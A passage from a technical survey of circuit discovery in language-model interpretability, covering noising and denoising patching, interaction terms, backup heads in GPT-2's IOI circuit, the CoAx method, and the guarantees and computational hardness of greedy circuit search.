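Faithfulness and completeness also require different edges from these gates. A minimal faithful circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by how badly the model does the task after the circuit is removed. By this measure, a complete circuit needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. Wang and colleagues had tested completeness by comparing the circuit and the model after the same knockouts. Chen and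 colleagues replaced that test because its results varied too much with the sample of knockouts.

To fix this, they run each method with both kinds of patching and combine the scores, which at most doubles the computation. For instance, ACDC adds the two increases in KL divergence and compares the total with its threshold. The table gives the model's accuracy on IOI after removing a 500-edge circuit, so lower numbers mean a more complete circuit.

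| Method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| EAP | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

EAP gains the most, as expected, because it misses OR gates entirely. Denoising alone provides nearly all the improvement in completeness, but its circuits are clearly less faithful. Combining the two keeps faithfulness at about the level of noising alone for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and raises it for EAP. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, the researchers acknowledged that without a significant gain in faithfulness, it was hard to show an advantage over existing circuits.

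The sorting rule mislabels some ADDER edges as AND edges if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size. They also note that the rule cannot identify an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Switching one input of an XOR gate changes the output from either starting point, so its edges would appear in both circuits and be mislabelled as ADDER edges, as would the cancelling pair.

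### Splitting the noising effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a more general account that does not depend on gates. Every component in a transformer has a bypass: the residual stream carries information around it, and so do the other heads in its layer. Noising a head leaves the bypass on the clean prompt, while denoising leaves it on the corrupted prompt. The difference between the two effects is

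$$\text{INT}(M) = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a'),$$

and therefore

$$\text{NIE}(M) = \text{PIE}(M) + \text{INT}(M).$$

The denoising effect passes only through the component. INT, the mediated interaction, measures how much more the component contributes when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt. Computing INT takes four runs: a clean run, a corrupted run, and each of these again with the component patched.

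In the OR case, where B is A's entire bypass, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Adding this to A's denoising effect of 1 gives a noising effect of 0. In the AND case, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so A's noising effect of 1 comes entirely from the interaction. For the cancelling pair, INT is 0.

Removing several components adds further terms. Write $Y_S$ for the logit difference on the clean prompt when every component in the set $S$ has its corrupted activation, so $Y_\varnothing$ is the ordinary clean run. The effect of patching a set $C$ is then

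$$Y_\varnothing - Y_C = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T),$$

where the cross-interaction of a subset $T$ is

$$\text{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y_R.$$

For two components this comes to

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = Y_{\{A\}} + Y_{\{B\}} - Y_{\{A,B\}} - Y_\varnothing.$$

Each noising effect also splits into PIE and INT, so the effect of patching a set has three parts: the separate denoising effects, each component's interaction with its bypass, and the cross-interactions among the patched components. Single-component patching can measure the first two but not the third, which has about 67 million terms for a set of 26 heads. Faithfulness also depends on these cross-interactions, because it measures the effect of patching everything outside the circuit at once.

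INT and cross-interaction have opposite signs in the two-head cases because they subtract in opposite directions. INT is A's effect with B clean minus A's effect with B corrupted, while cross-interaction is how much A's noising effect grows once B has been removed. In the OR case, A becomes more important without B, so INT is −1 and the cross-interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = +1. In the AND case, A becomes useless without B, so INT is +1 and the cross-interaction is 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1.

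The signs mirror each other exactly only because B is the whole of A's bypass. In a real model, a head's bypass contains far more than one other head, so INT does not show which components the head interacts with.

### Distance and curvature

The size of INT depends on how far patching moves the activations and on how curved the rest of the model is between them. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

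$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\, \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|.$$

Here $P$ is the parallelogram whose corners are the values of the residual stream in the four runs, and $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over $P$. The proof is to write INT as a change in a change, then apply the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each direction.

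As a one-dimensional example of the identity, let $\Psi(z) = z^2$ and let the residual stream be 0 on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt, the component adds 2 and the bypass adds 3. INT is then $5^2 - 2^2 - 3^2 + 0 = 12$. The identity gives the same value, since the second derivative is 2 everywhere and $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$.

INT is zero if either change is zero, or if the two changes have additive effects on the output, as they do when $\Psi$ is linear between the four points. So when the prompts are very similar, interactions should be small, and the rankings by noising and denoising effect should agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this with exact patching and the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" with a later year, and the corrupted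 prompts end the first date in 01.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

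For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, it hardly matters which effect a search uses. Researchers could therefore avoid most interactions by choosing very similar prompts, but that can also hide part of the mechanism. For example, exchanging the names in IOI hides the induction heads.

The lowest correlations may overstate the problem for circuit search. They are computed over every head in the model, including many with effects near zero, but a search only needs the order to be right near the top of the ranking.

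Interactions are also nearly absent from some models that researchers use to test circuit discovery. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so the correct circuit is known in advance. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can therefore be nonzero only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts.

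Of the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection, 99 had an INT below 0.00001 in magnitude for every component and prompt pair. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had an effect. A method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained model.

### Which heads each ranking misses

In GPT-2 small with the three-name IOI prompts, INT is large for many heads, and its sign depends largely on the head's role. The ranks below cover all 144 heads, from the most positive effect to the most negative.

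| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
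| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

All three name movers have negative INT, as in the OR case. Each restores much of the correct answer when everything else is corrupted, but contributes much less when everything else works. Head 9.6 is more extreme than 9.9. It has the second-largest denoising effect, yet removing it from a clean run improves the logit difference, so it ranks third from the bottom by signed noising effect.

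The four backup heads that behave most like name movers (10.10, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.0) rank between 4 and 12 by denoising effect but between 15 and 128 by noising effect. All but 9.0 would still make the top 26.

The heads that detect the repeated name and pass on that information behave like the AND case. They aren't useful in a corrupted prompt without a repeated name, so restoring just one has almost no effect. Ranking heads by denoising effect leaves eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads out of the top 26, while ranking by noising effect includes all nine.

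In the ranks that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report, the top 26 heads by signed noising effect include 19 of the 26 heads in the manual circuit, and the top 26 by signed denoising effect include 14. Both lists omit the two negative name movers because of the sign of their effects. Ranking by magnitude would recover them, and would also add head 9.6 to the noising list. It would not recover heads such as 4.11, whose denoising effect is close to zero.

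### Removing 144 heads costs less than removing 26

The largest cross-interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report is between the IOI circuit and the rest of the model's heads. Patching the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Patching just the circuit heads lowered it more in 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs.

The expansion accounts for the gap. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67, which matches the measured total up to rounding. The outside heads therefore help the model while the circuit works, but once the circuit is patched they push towards the wrong name, and patching them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. No single score for these heads could be right in both situations,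 because the sign of their effect changes.

Pairs of heads inside the circuit also interact. All 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative cross-interactions, the lowest being −0.503. This is the AND pattern, and it makes sense for heads that work in series, because an S-inhibition head has little to pass on when it no longer receives the position of the repeated name.

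A positive cross-interaction does not always mean redundancy. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. For example, removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, and a smaller harm is an increase in the formula. Distinguishing this case from a backup requires looking at the effects themselves as well as the sign of their interaction.

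The greater-than task gives a clearer example of overlap. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the model's score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate drops. Earlier work described the early MLPs mostly as a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it, and did not test them in combination.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022, are an example of self-repair, where some components compensate for the loss of others. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by how far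 that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. The effect should have been larger, because ablation removes that contribution and can also disrupt later layers that use it. In the examples examined, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more. For instance, layer 20 made up for part of the contribution lost by ablating layer 18. Some later MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, also compensated by pushing it down less when there was less to counteract.

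Both kinds of compensation make a component's noising effect too small. The Hydra effect was surprising because the model had trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors the development of backup components. McGrath and colleagues note that the name overstates the repair, because the compensation is usually partial.

In GPT-2 small, the repair can be nearly complete. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of all three name movers to zero on IOI prompts. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

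Not every individual backup head responds this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head's noising effect changed after the three name movers were removed. For three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0), it changed by less than 0.02. These three heads must therefore overlap with other parts of the model, although their negative INT had suggested that they duplicate the name movers.

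Two less obvious heads changed the most. The effect of head 10.2 rose from +0.05 to +0.31, and that of head 11.2, which normally favours the wrong name, rose from −0.36 to +0.24. Together they account for four-fifths of the summed change across all eight backup heads (about 1.06).

The two studies are not directly comparable because Gong and colleagues replaced head outputs with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a three-name prompt. A head's direct contribution is also a different measure from its noising effect. But the results are compatible, because a group of heads can repair most of the damage even if several of its members hardly react.

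### Looking for backups directly

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) is a method by Gong and colleagues for finding these heads. It starts from a known primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and looks for heads that become more important when $S$ is ablated.

1. Run the model normally and store the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate $S$ and store the new logits.
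4. Ablate $S$ and each candidate together, and measure how much the logits change from those in step 3.
5. Rank the candidates by the size of the change in step 4 minus the size of the change in step 2.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability in the normal run. The method therefore needs neither a correct answer nor gradients. It takes 284 forward runs over the prompts to score 141 candidates. Scoring every head in GPT-2 small with 48 prompts took 5.7 seconds on one GPU, and scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

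Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can be insufficient however precise they are. In their construction, a backup with activation $b$ affects the output through

$$q + (1 - q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary set works and 0 once it is gone. While $q = 1$, the value of $b$ makes no difference, so the backup's gradient and ablation effect are both zero, the same as for an irrelevant head. When $q = 0$, the output depends entirely on $b$.

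They also show that removing $S$ changes a head's effect by the sum of all the head's interactions with members of $S$. If $S$ contains three name movers, this sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. A single comparison of the head's effect with and without $S$ gives the total, but terms with opposite signs can cancel. For a single output number such as the logit difference, this total is the cross-interaction between the head and the group $S$.

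They tested the ranking against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They scored it by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
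| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx, pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| Gradient method, after removal minus before | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from the before-and-after comparison, since a gradient method used the same way does almost as well. Pairwise interactions alone also recover nearly all the signal, but measuring them separately takes twice as many runs. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the score fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is disrupted.

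The benchmark favours this kind of method because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by knocking out the same name movers as CoAx does, then selecting heads whose direct effect passed a threshold. Even with a score of 0.941, only four of the eight top-ranked heads are documented backups, and only six of the top 20.

Ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlates with that of the name movers in the intact model scores 0.93. Backup heads in real models are evidently less dormant than the backup in the proof.

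Other tests do not depend on those labels. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the top eight CoAx heads at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they did the same to the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Adding the eight CoAx heads to an incomplete circuit also cut the gap between its response to losing the name movers and the full model's response, from 0.47 to 0.24. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal instead cut the gap to 0.18, but removing those heads changed the model's output in ways that resembled the loss of the real backups much less.

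Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests on four groups of heads in the IOI and induction tasks, CoAx scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, heads chosen by CoAx completed an induction circuit better than random heads, and in five they also did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads.

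CoAx also requires choosing which heads to remove first. Treating each head in turn as the primary set, which means testing all 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small, would miss some backups because they respond only when more heads are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the cross-interaction of head 11.2 is +0.008 with name mover 9.9 alone and +0.596 with all three name movers.

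## What greedy search guarantees and how hard the exact problem is

Greedy searches can fail when components interact, but theoretical results put some limits on the failure. These results describe what kind of circuit a greedy search is sure to return, when that guarantee fails, and how much computation it would take to find the smallest circuit. Most of them assume that a search can measure the faithfulness of any candidate exactly, so any shortfall comes from the search or the metric, not from inaccurate scores.

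### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues define four increasingly strict kinds of minimal circuit for any pass-or-fail test of faithfulness. The weakest, quasi-minimality, comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025).

Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

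$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, and the output is the XOR of all six nodes. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit passes the test if it outputs $x_2$ for all four possible inputs. Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 pass.

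| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides passing the test | Circuits in the example | One of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component makes it fail | 16 | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it fail | 8 | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | 5 | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit in the network is smaller | 1 | $\{v_1\}$ |

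The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ shows why single removals are a weak test. Node $v_1$ is enough by itself, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ only cancel each other. But all three nodes look essential when removed one at a time, since the output is always 0 without $v_1$ and is $x_1 \oplus x_2$ without $v_2$ or $v_3$. A search that deletes one node at a time therefore can't get from three nodes to one.

A greedy search that starts from the whole network does even worse. It deletes $v_6$, finds that every other removal breaks the circuit, and stops with five nodes, whatever order it uses. (Hadad and colleagues present this five-node circuit as quasi-minimal and nothing stronger, but it is locally minimal too, since all five removals make it fail.)

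### What each search costs in faithfulness checks

Like ACDC, the basic greedy algorithm tests each component of the full network once and deletes it if the remaining circuit still passes the check. With $n$ components this takes $n$ checks, but one pass does not guarantee even local minimality, because a later deletion can make a component kept earlier unnecessary.

For example, take three components that each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when patched, with the combined output

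$$C + \mathrm{ReLU}(B - A).$$

The full model outputs 1. If the search tests $A$ first, deleting it raises the output to 2, so the search keeps it. Deleting $B$ then changes nothing, so the search removes it. Now $A$ has nothing left to suppress, but the search doesn't test it again. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would remove $A$ and guarantee a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, each pass removes one component, so the number of checks is $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1$, which grows as $n^2$.

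A binary search needs far fewer tests. It puts the components in some order and tests the circuit that remains after deleting the first half. If that circuit passes, the search tries deleting more components, and if it fails, fewer. The search ends at some $j$ where the circuit passes with the first $j$ components deleted but fails with the first $j+1$ deleted. Removing component $j+1$ therefore breaks the final circuit, which makes that circuit quasi-minimal. Every component after $j+1$ stays in the circuit, whether or not it is useful.

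| Search | Guarantee | Growth in checks | 144 heads | 32,923 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit | $O(\log n)$ | 8 | 16 |
| One greedy pass | Visits a quasi-minimal circuit | $O(n)$ | 144 | 32,923 |
| Repeated passes | Returns a locally minimal circuit | $O(n^2)$ | Up to 10,440 | Up to 542 million |

Binary search depends heavily on the order of the components. If it sorts them by attribution score, from lowest to highest, it chooses a cut-off in that ranking, so the quality of the ranking limits the quality of the circuit.

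### When adding components cannot hurt

Greedy deletion has a much stronger guarantee if the test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when any components are added. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass then returns a subset-minimal circuit.

To prove this, suppose the search returns $C$, but some smaller circuit $C'$ inside $C$ also passes. Choose a component that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the search tested that component, the circuit without it still contained all of $C'$. By monotonicity, that circuit would have passed and the search would have deleted the component, so $C'$ cannot exist.

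Without monotonicity, the guarantee can fail. Their counterexample has three hidden units with the output

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x,$$

which equals $x$ for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any one unit changes the output, so greedy deletion keeps all three, although the last is enough. The first two are a cancelling pair, and adding more such pairs produces as many counterexamples as one likes.

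A subset-minimal circuit can be much larger than the smallest circuit that passes. Suppose a circuit passes if it contains $A$, or if it contains all of $B_1, \dots, B_9$. This test is monotonic. If the search tries removing $A$ first, it deletes $A$ and must then keep all nine $B_i$. If it tries removing any $B_i$ first, it ends with $A$ alone.

The usual tests of faithfulness are not monotonic, because restoring one half of a cancelling pair can make a circuit worse. Hadad and colleagues therefore construct a monotonic test. It requires the circuit to stay close to the model for every input in a small neighbourhood, whatever values the patched components take from a neighbourhood at least as large. Adding a component to the circuit replaces a range of possible values with the component's actual value, which was already in the range, so the larger circuit has fewer cases to pass.

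This argument also requires that the values different components take on different inputs can occur together on a single input. This is a strong condition for a deep network, because the values of later neurons depend on those of earlier ones.

### Blocking sets and a lower bound

A search that returns 17 components does not show whether 12 would have been enough. Hadad and colleagues get a lower bound on circuit size from blocking sets, which are groups of components such that every passing circuit includes at least one member. Under a monotonic test, these are exactly the groups whose removal makes the full model fail.

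Every passing circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Conversely, any circuit that contains at least one component from each blocking set must pass. If it failed, the components outside it would form a blocking set, and the circuit would contain none of them. The smallest passing circuit is therefore the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set.

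Suppose a test passes with either $A$ alone or $B$ and $C$ together. No single removal makes the full model fail, so there are no blocking sets of size one. The smallest blocking sets are $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$, and their minimum hitting set is $\{A\}$.

The algorithm can find a smallest circuit without finding every blocking set. It checks groups of one component, then two, then three, for blocking sets, and computes a minimum hitting set of those found so far. The size of this hitting set is a lower bound on the size of a smallest circuit, because a circuit must hit every blocking set, including those not yet found. If the hitting set passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit and the search can stop.

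Ordinary one-at-a-time patching finds blocking sets of size one. Testing larger groups reveals redundancy but requires many more model runs. There are about 498,000 groups of up to three among 144 heads. That many runs would be feasible with ordinary patching, but the bound is only proved for monotonic tests. Finding a minimum hitting set is also NP-hard in general, although modern solvers often find one quickly.

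### Experiments on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tried these methods on four image networks. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three. A convolutional filter is a small pattern detector applied across the whole image. Each circuit covered a batch of three images and passed if its output stayed within a set tolerance of the full model's. For the classifiers, the output was the logit of the correct class.

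They ran the same one-pass greedy search with two versions of the test. One checked only the sampled images. The other used a verifier, a program that proves a property for every input in a region, to certify that the circuit stayed within the tolerance for all slightly altered versions of the images. They joined the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input so that the verifier could bound the difference between their outputs.

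| Network | Components | Sampled test: time | Size | Robust | Certified test: time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |

"Robust" is the share of circuits from the sampled test that also held for the altered images. Most did not hold. The certified circuits all held by construction, and they were only slightly larger. The search was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the metric. A circuit can be minimal for three images and still fail on almost identical ones.

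Certification can also lead to smaller circuits. In a separate experiment that varied the patched values, certified MNIST circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 when the patched neurons were set to zero. This is probably because the certified test took its patches from images close to the original, whereas zero can be far from a neuron's usual output.

The minimality experiment used 50 MNIST images, one at a time, and the test designed to be monotonic, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. The researchers divided the groups, up to 6,579 per image, among 14 parallel workers. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound. In some runs, one greedy pass found a circuit that matched the bound, so it was as small as possible. Some of the hitting sets also passed the test, which certified them as smallest circuits.

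Binary search was fastest but returned larger circuits than greedy deletion did, and the hitting-set method was slowest. The experiment shows that greedy search can be optimal on a trained network, at least one with 34 neurons. It gives little evidence about how often this happens in language models, which are far too large for this kind of certification.

### Guarantees for growing a circuit

Greedy searches that add components have a different kind of guarantee. Suppose there is room for $k$ components, and let $F(S)$ be the score of a set $S$, with $F(\varnothing) = 0$. The score is monotone if adding a component never lowers it. It is submodular if each component adds less when more of the others are already present:

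$$F(S \cup \{c\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T \cup \{c\}) - F(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } c \notin T.$$

In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if $F$ is both monotone and submodular, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible score, or about 63%. To see why, consider the gap between the current score and the best one. Adding all $k$ components of the best set would close the gap. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least as much as their joint gain, so one of them must close at least $1/k$ of the gap alone. Greedy selection does at least this well at every step, and after $k$ steps the remaining share of the gap is at most

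$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k \le \frac{1}{e}.$$

An OR gate satisfies submodularity because the second input adds nothing once the first is present, but an AND gate violates it. Let $F$ be the output of an AND of components $A$ and $B$. Adding $B$ to the empty set gains 0, but adding it to $\{A\}$ gains 1, and submodularity requires that the gain from adding a component never increase as the set grows.

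A weaker guarantee covers scores that are only partly submodular. In 2011, Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe defined the submodularity ratio $\gamma$, roughly the smallest value, over all the sets that matter, of

$$\frac{\text{sum of the components' separate gains}}{\text{their joint gain}}.$$

For a monotone score, greedy selection then reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the optimum. A ratio of 1 gives the original 63%, a ratio of 0.5 gives 39%, and a ratio of 0.1 gives less than 10%.

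For the AND gate, the separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 1, so $\gamma = 0$ and greedy selection has no guarantee. Its actual result can be nearly as bad. Suppose a third component contributes 0.01 by itself and the circuit can include two components. Greedy selection takes the third component first, then either $A$ or $B$, which adds nothing. It scores 0.01, while the best pair, $A$ and $B$, scores 1.

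The IOI circuit contains the same pattern. Induction head 5.5, for example, adds far more to the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt than when it runs on the corrupted one, which violates diminishing returns. The logit difference is also not monotone, because adding a negative name mover lowers it. So neither assumption behind the 63% guarantee holds for this task.

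The sum of attribution scores is easier to maximize. If all the scores are positive and any $k$ edges are allowed, taking the top $k$ is optimal. But this result and the 63% guarantee both assume a free choice of components, so neither applies to the rule that grows a circuit from the logits, which only considers edges that connect to the current circuit. In the earlier four-edge example, if the strong edge from the input to $B$ scored 999 instead of 9, greedy growth would still score 7, but the best pair would score 1,000.

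### Which circuit problems are intractable

Greedy search might be a poor choice if a fast exact method existed. Adolfi and colleagues studied whether one exists for multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. For most problems, they distinguish a local version, where the circuit only needs to work on known inputs, from a global one, where it must work on every possible input.

Finding a small circuit that gives the same output as the model is NP-hard even for a single input. A method that always solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size) could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

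One proof uses the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains $k$ points that are all joined to one another. Any graph can be turned into a network with four layers:

1. A single input neuron turns on one neuron for each point in the graph.
2. Each line in the graph has a neuron that turns on only if the neurons for both its end points are on.
3. The output neuron turns on only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ of the line neurons are on.

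A group of $k$ points has $k(k-1)/2$ lines between them only if every pair is joined, which makes the group a clique. A circuit with $k$ point neurons, $k(k-1)/2$ line neurons, the input and the output can therefore reproduce the model's output only if its points form a clique. For $k = 3$, checking for a clique means checking whether such a circuit exists with eight neurons. A fast way to find small circuits would also be a fast way to find cliques.

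Each line neuron is an AND gate, so a point neuron contributes nothing until its partners are in the circuit. This situation, which also makes greedy growth fail, occurs throughout the network. The construction has four layers and every connection has weight 1, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks with small weights.

| Problem | One or a few known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
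| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the model's output alone | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find a small set whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that produces a chosen output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
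| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another | Polynomial time | Open |

NP-complete problems can be translated into SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula, for which researchers have built good solvers. Finding a small circuit that works on all inputs is probably harder. This problem is in the class $\Sigma_2^p$, because after guessing the right circuit, one must still show that it works on every input. The small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit is a blocking set, so finding the smallest one is also hard.

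Approximate solutions can also be hard to find. For the optimisation versions of the first four problems, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, or within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method, including ones that give the right answer with high probability. These results do not rule out a polynomial-time method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the minimum size.

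The easy problems have weaker requirements. A quasi-minimal circuit only needs one component that is known to break the circuit when removed, and binary search can find one. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC's suitability for this problem explains both why it works as well as it does and why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any few neurons from a given set is also manageable when the set is small, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the set but not with the size of the network.

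They leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit with no limit on its size. For monotonic tests, the greedy proof above shows that $n$ checks are enough. But their definition removes all the neurons outside the circuit, which allows cancelling pairs and so breaks monotonicity.

### What the hardness results assume

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is intractable. The NP-hardness results, and those for the harder classes in the table, rule out polynomial-time methods only if P ≠ NP, which is unproven. Ruling out randomised polynomial-time methods requires the slightly stronger assumption that they cannot solve NP-complete problems.

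Adolfi and colleagues also show that, for most of the hard problems, small values of many quantities, such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit, would not help, provided that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are different. This conjecture is also open. It follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, but this is no longer a reason to believe it, because OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). The refutation does not show that FPT and W[1] are the same.

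None of the results in the table depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, some NP-complete problems have faster algorithms than expected, but these can still be far too slow. Even a method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps for $n$ edges would need more than $10^{54}$ steps for the 32,923 edges of GPT-2 small.

Hardness results also describe the worst case. The clique network was built to make circuits hard to find, and circuits in trained networks might be easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the unreliable results of existing methods are evidence against it. The MNIST runs where greedy deletion met the lower bound are a small piece of evidence for it.

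### Checking every circuit in tiny networks

In a small enough network, checking every possible circuit avoids search errors. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It has 18 connections, so there are only 262,144 ways to keep or remove them. They ran each circuit with everything else deleted and called it perfect if it always gave the right answer.

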